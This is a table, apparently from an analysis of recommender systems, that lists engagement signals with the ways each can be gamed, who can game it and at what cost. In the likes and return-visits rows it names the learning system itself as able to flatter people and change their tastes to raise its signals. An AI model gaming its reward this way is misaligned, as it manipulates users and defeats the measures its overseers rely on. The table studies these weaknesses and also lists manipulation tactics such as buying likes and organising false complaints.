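| Signal | How to game it | Who can do it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves | Ask for them, or make posts too dense to read once | Creators | Low |
| Replies and long comments | Provoke arguments | Creators | Low |
| Likes and thumbs-up ratings | Buy them, prompt for them or flatter people | Creators, company, learning system | Low |
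| Reports and "not interested" | Organise false complaints | Users | Low, but higher with caps and trust scores |
| Surveys in the feed | Reword questions or publish only the good results | Company | Low for the company, high for creators |
| Regret the next day | Choose when and whom to ask | Company | Low |
| Stated ideals and goals | Make items look worthier than they are, or claim admirable tastes | Creators, users | Low |
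| Return visits | Build habits or change people's tastes | Company, learning system | High, because it takes weeks or months |
| Order of posting | Post more often | Creators | Very low |
| Feed rules that users write | Add popular keywords or write to suit the model | Creators | Low for keywords, moderate for language models |
| Estimated enrichment | Undervalue what people would do instead | Company | Low, and hard for outsiders to detect |
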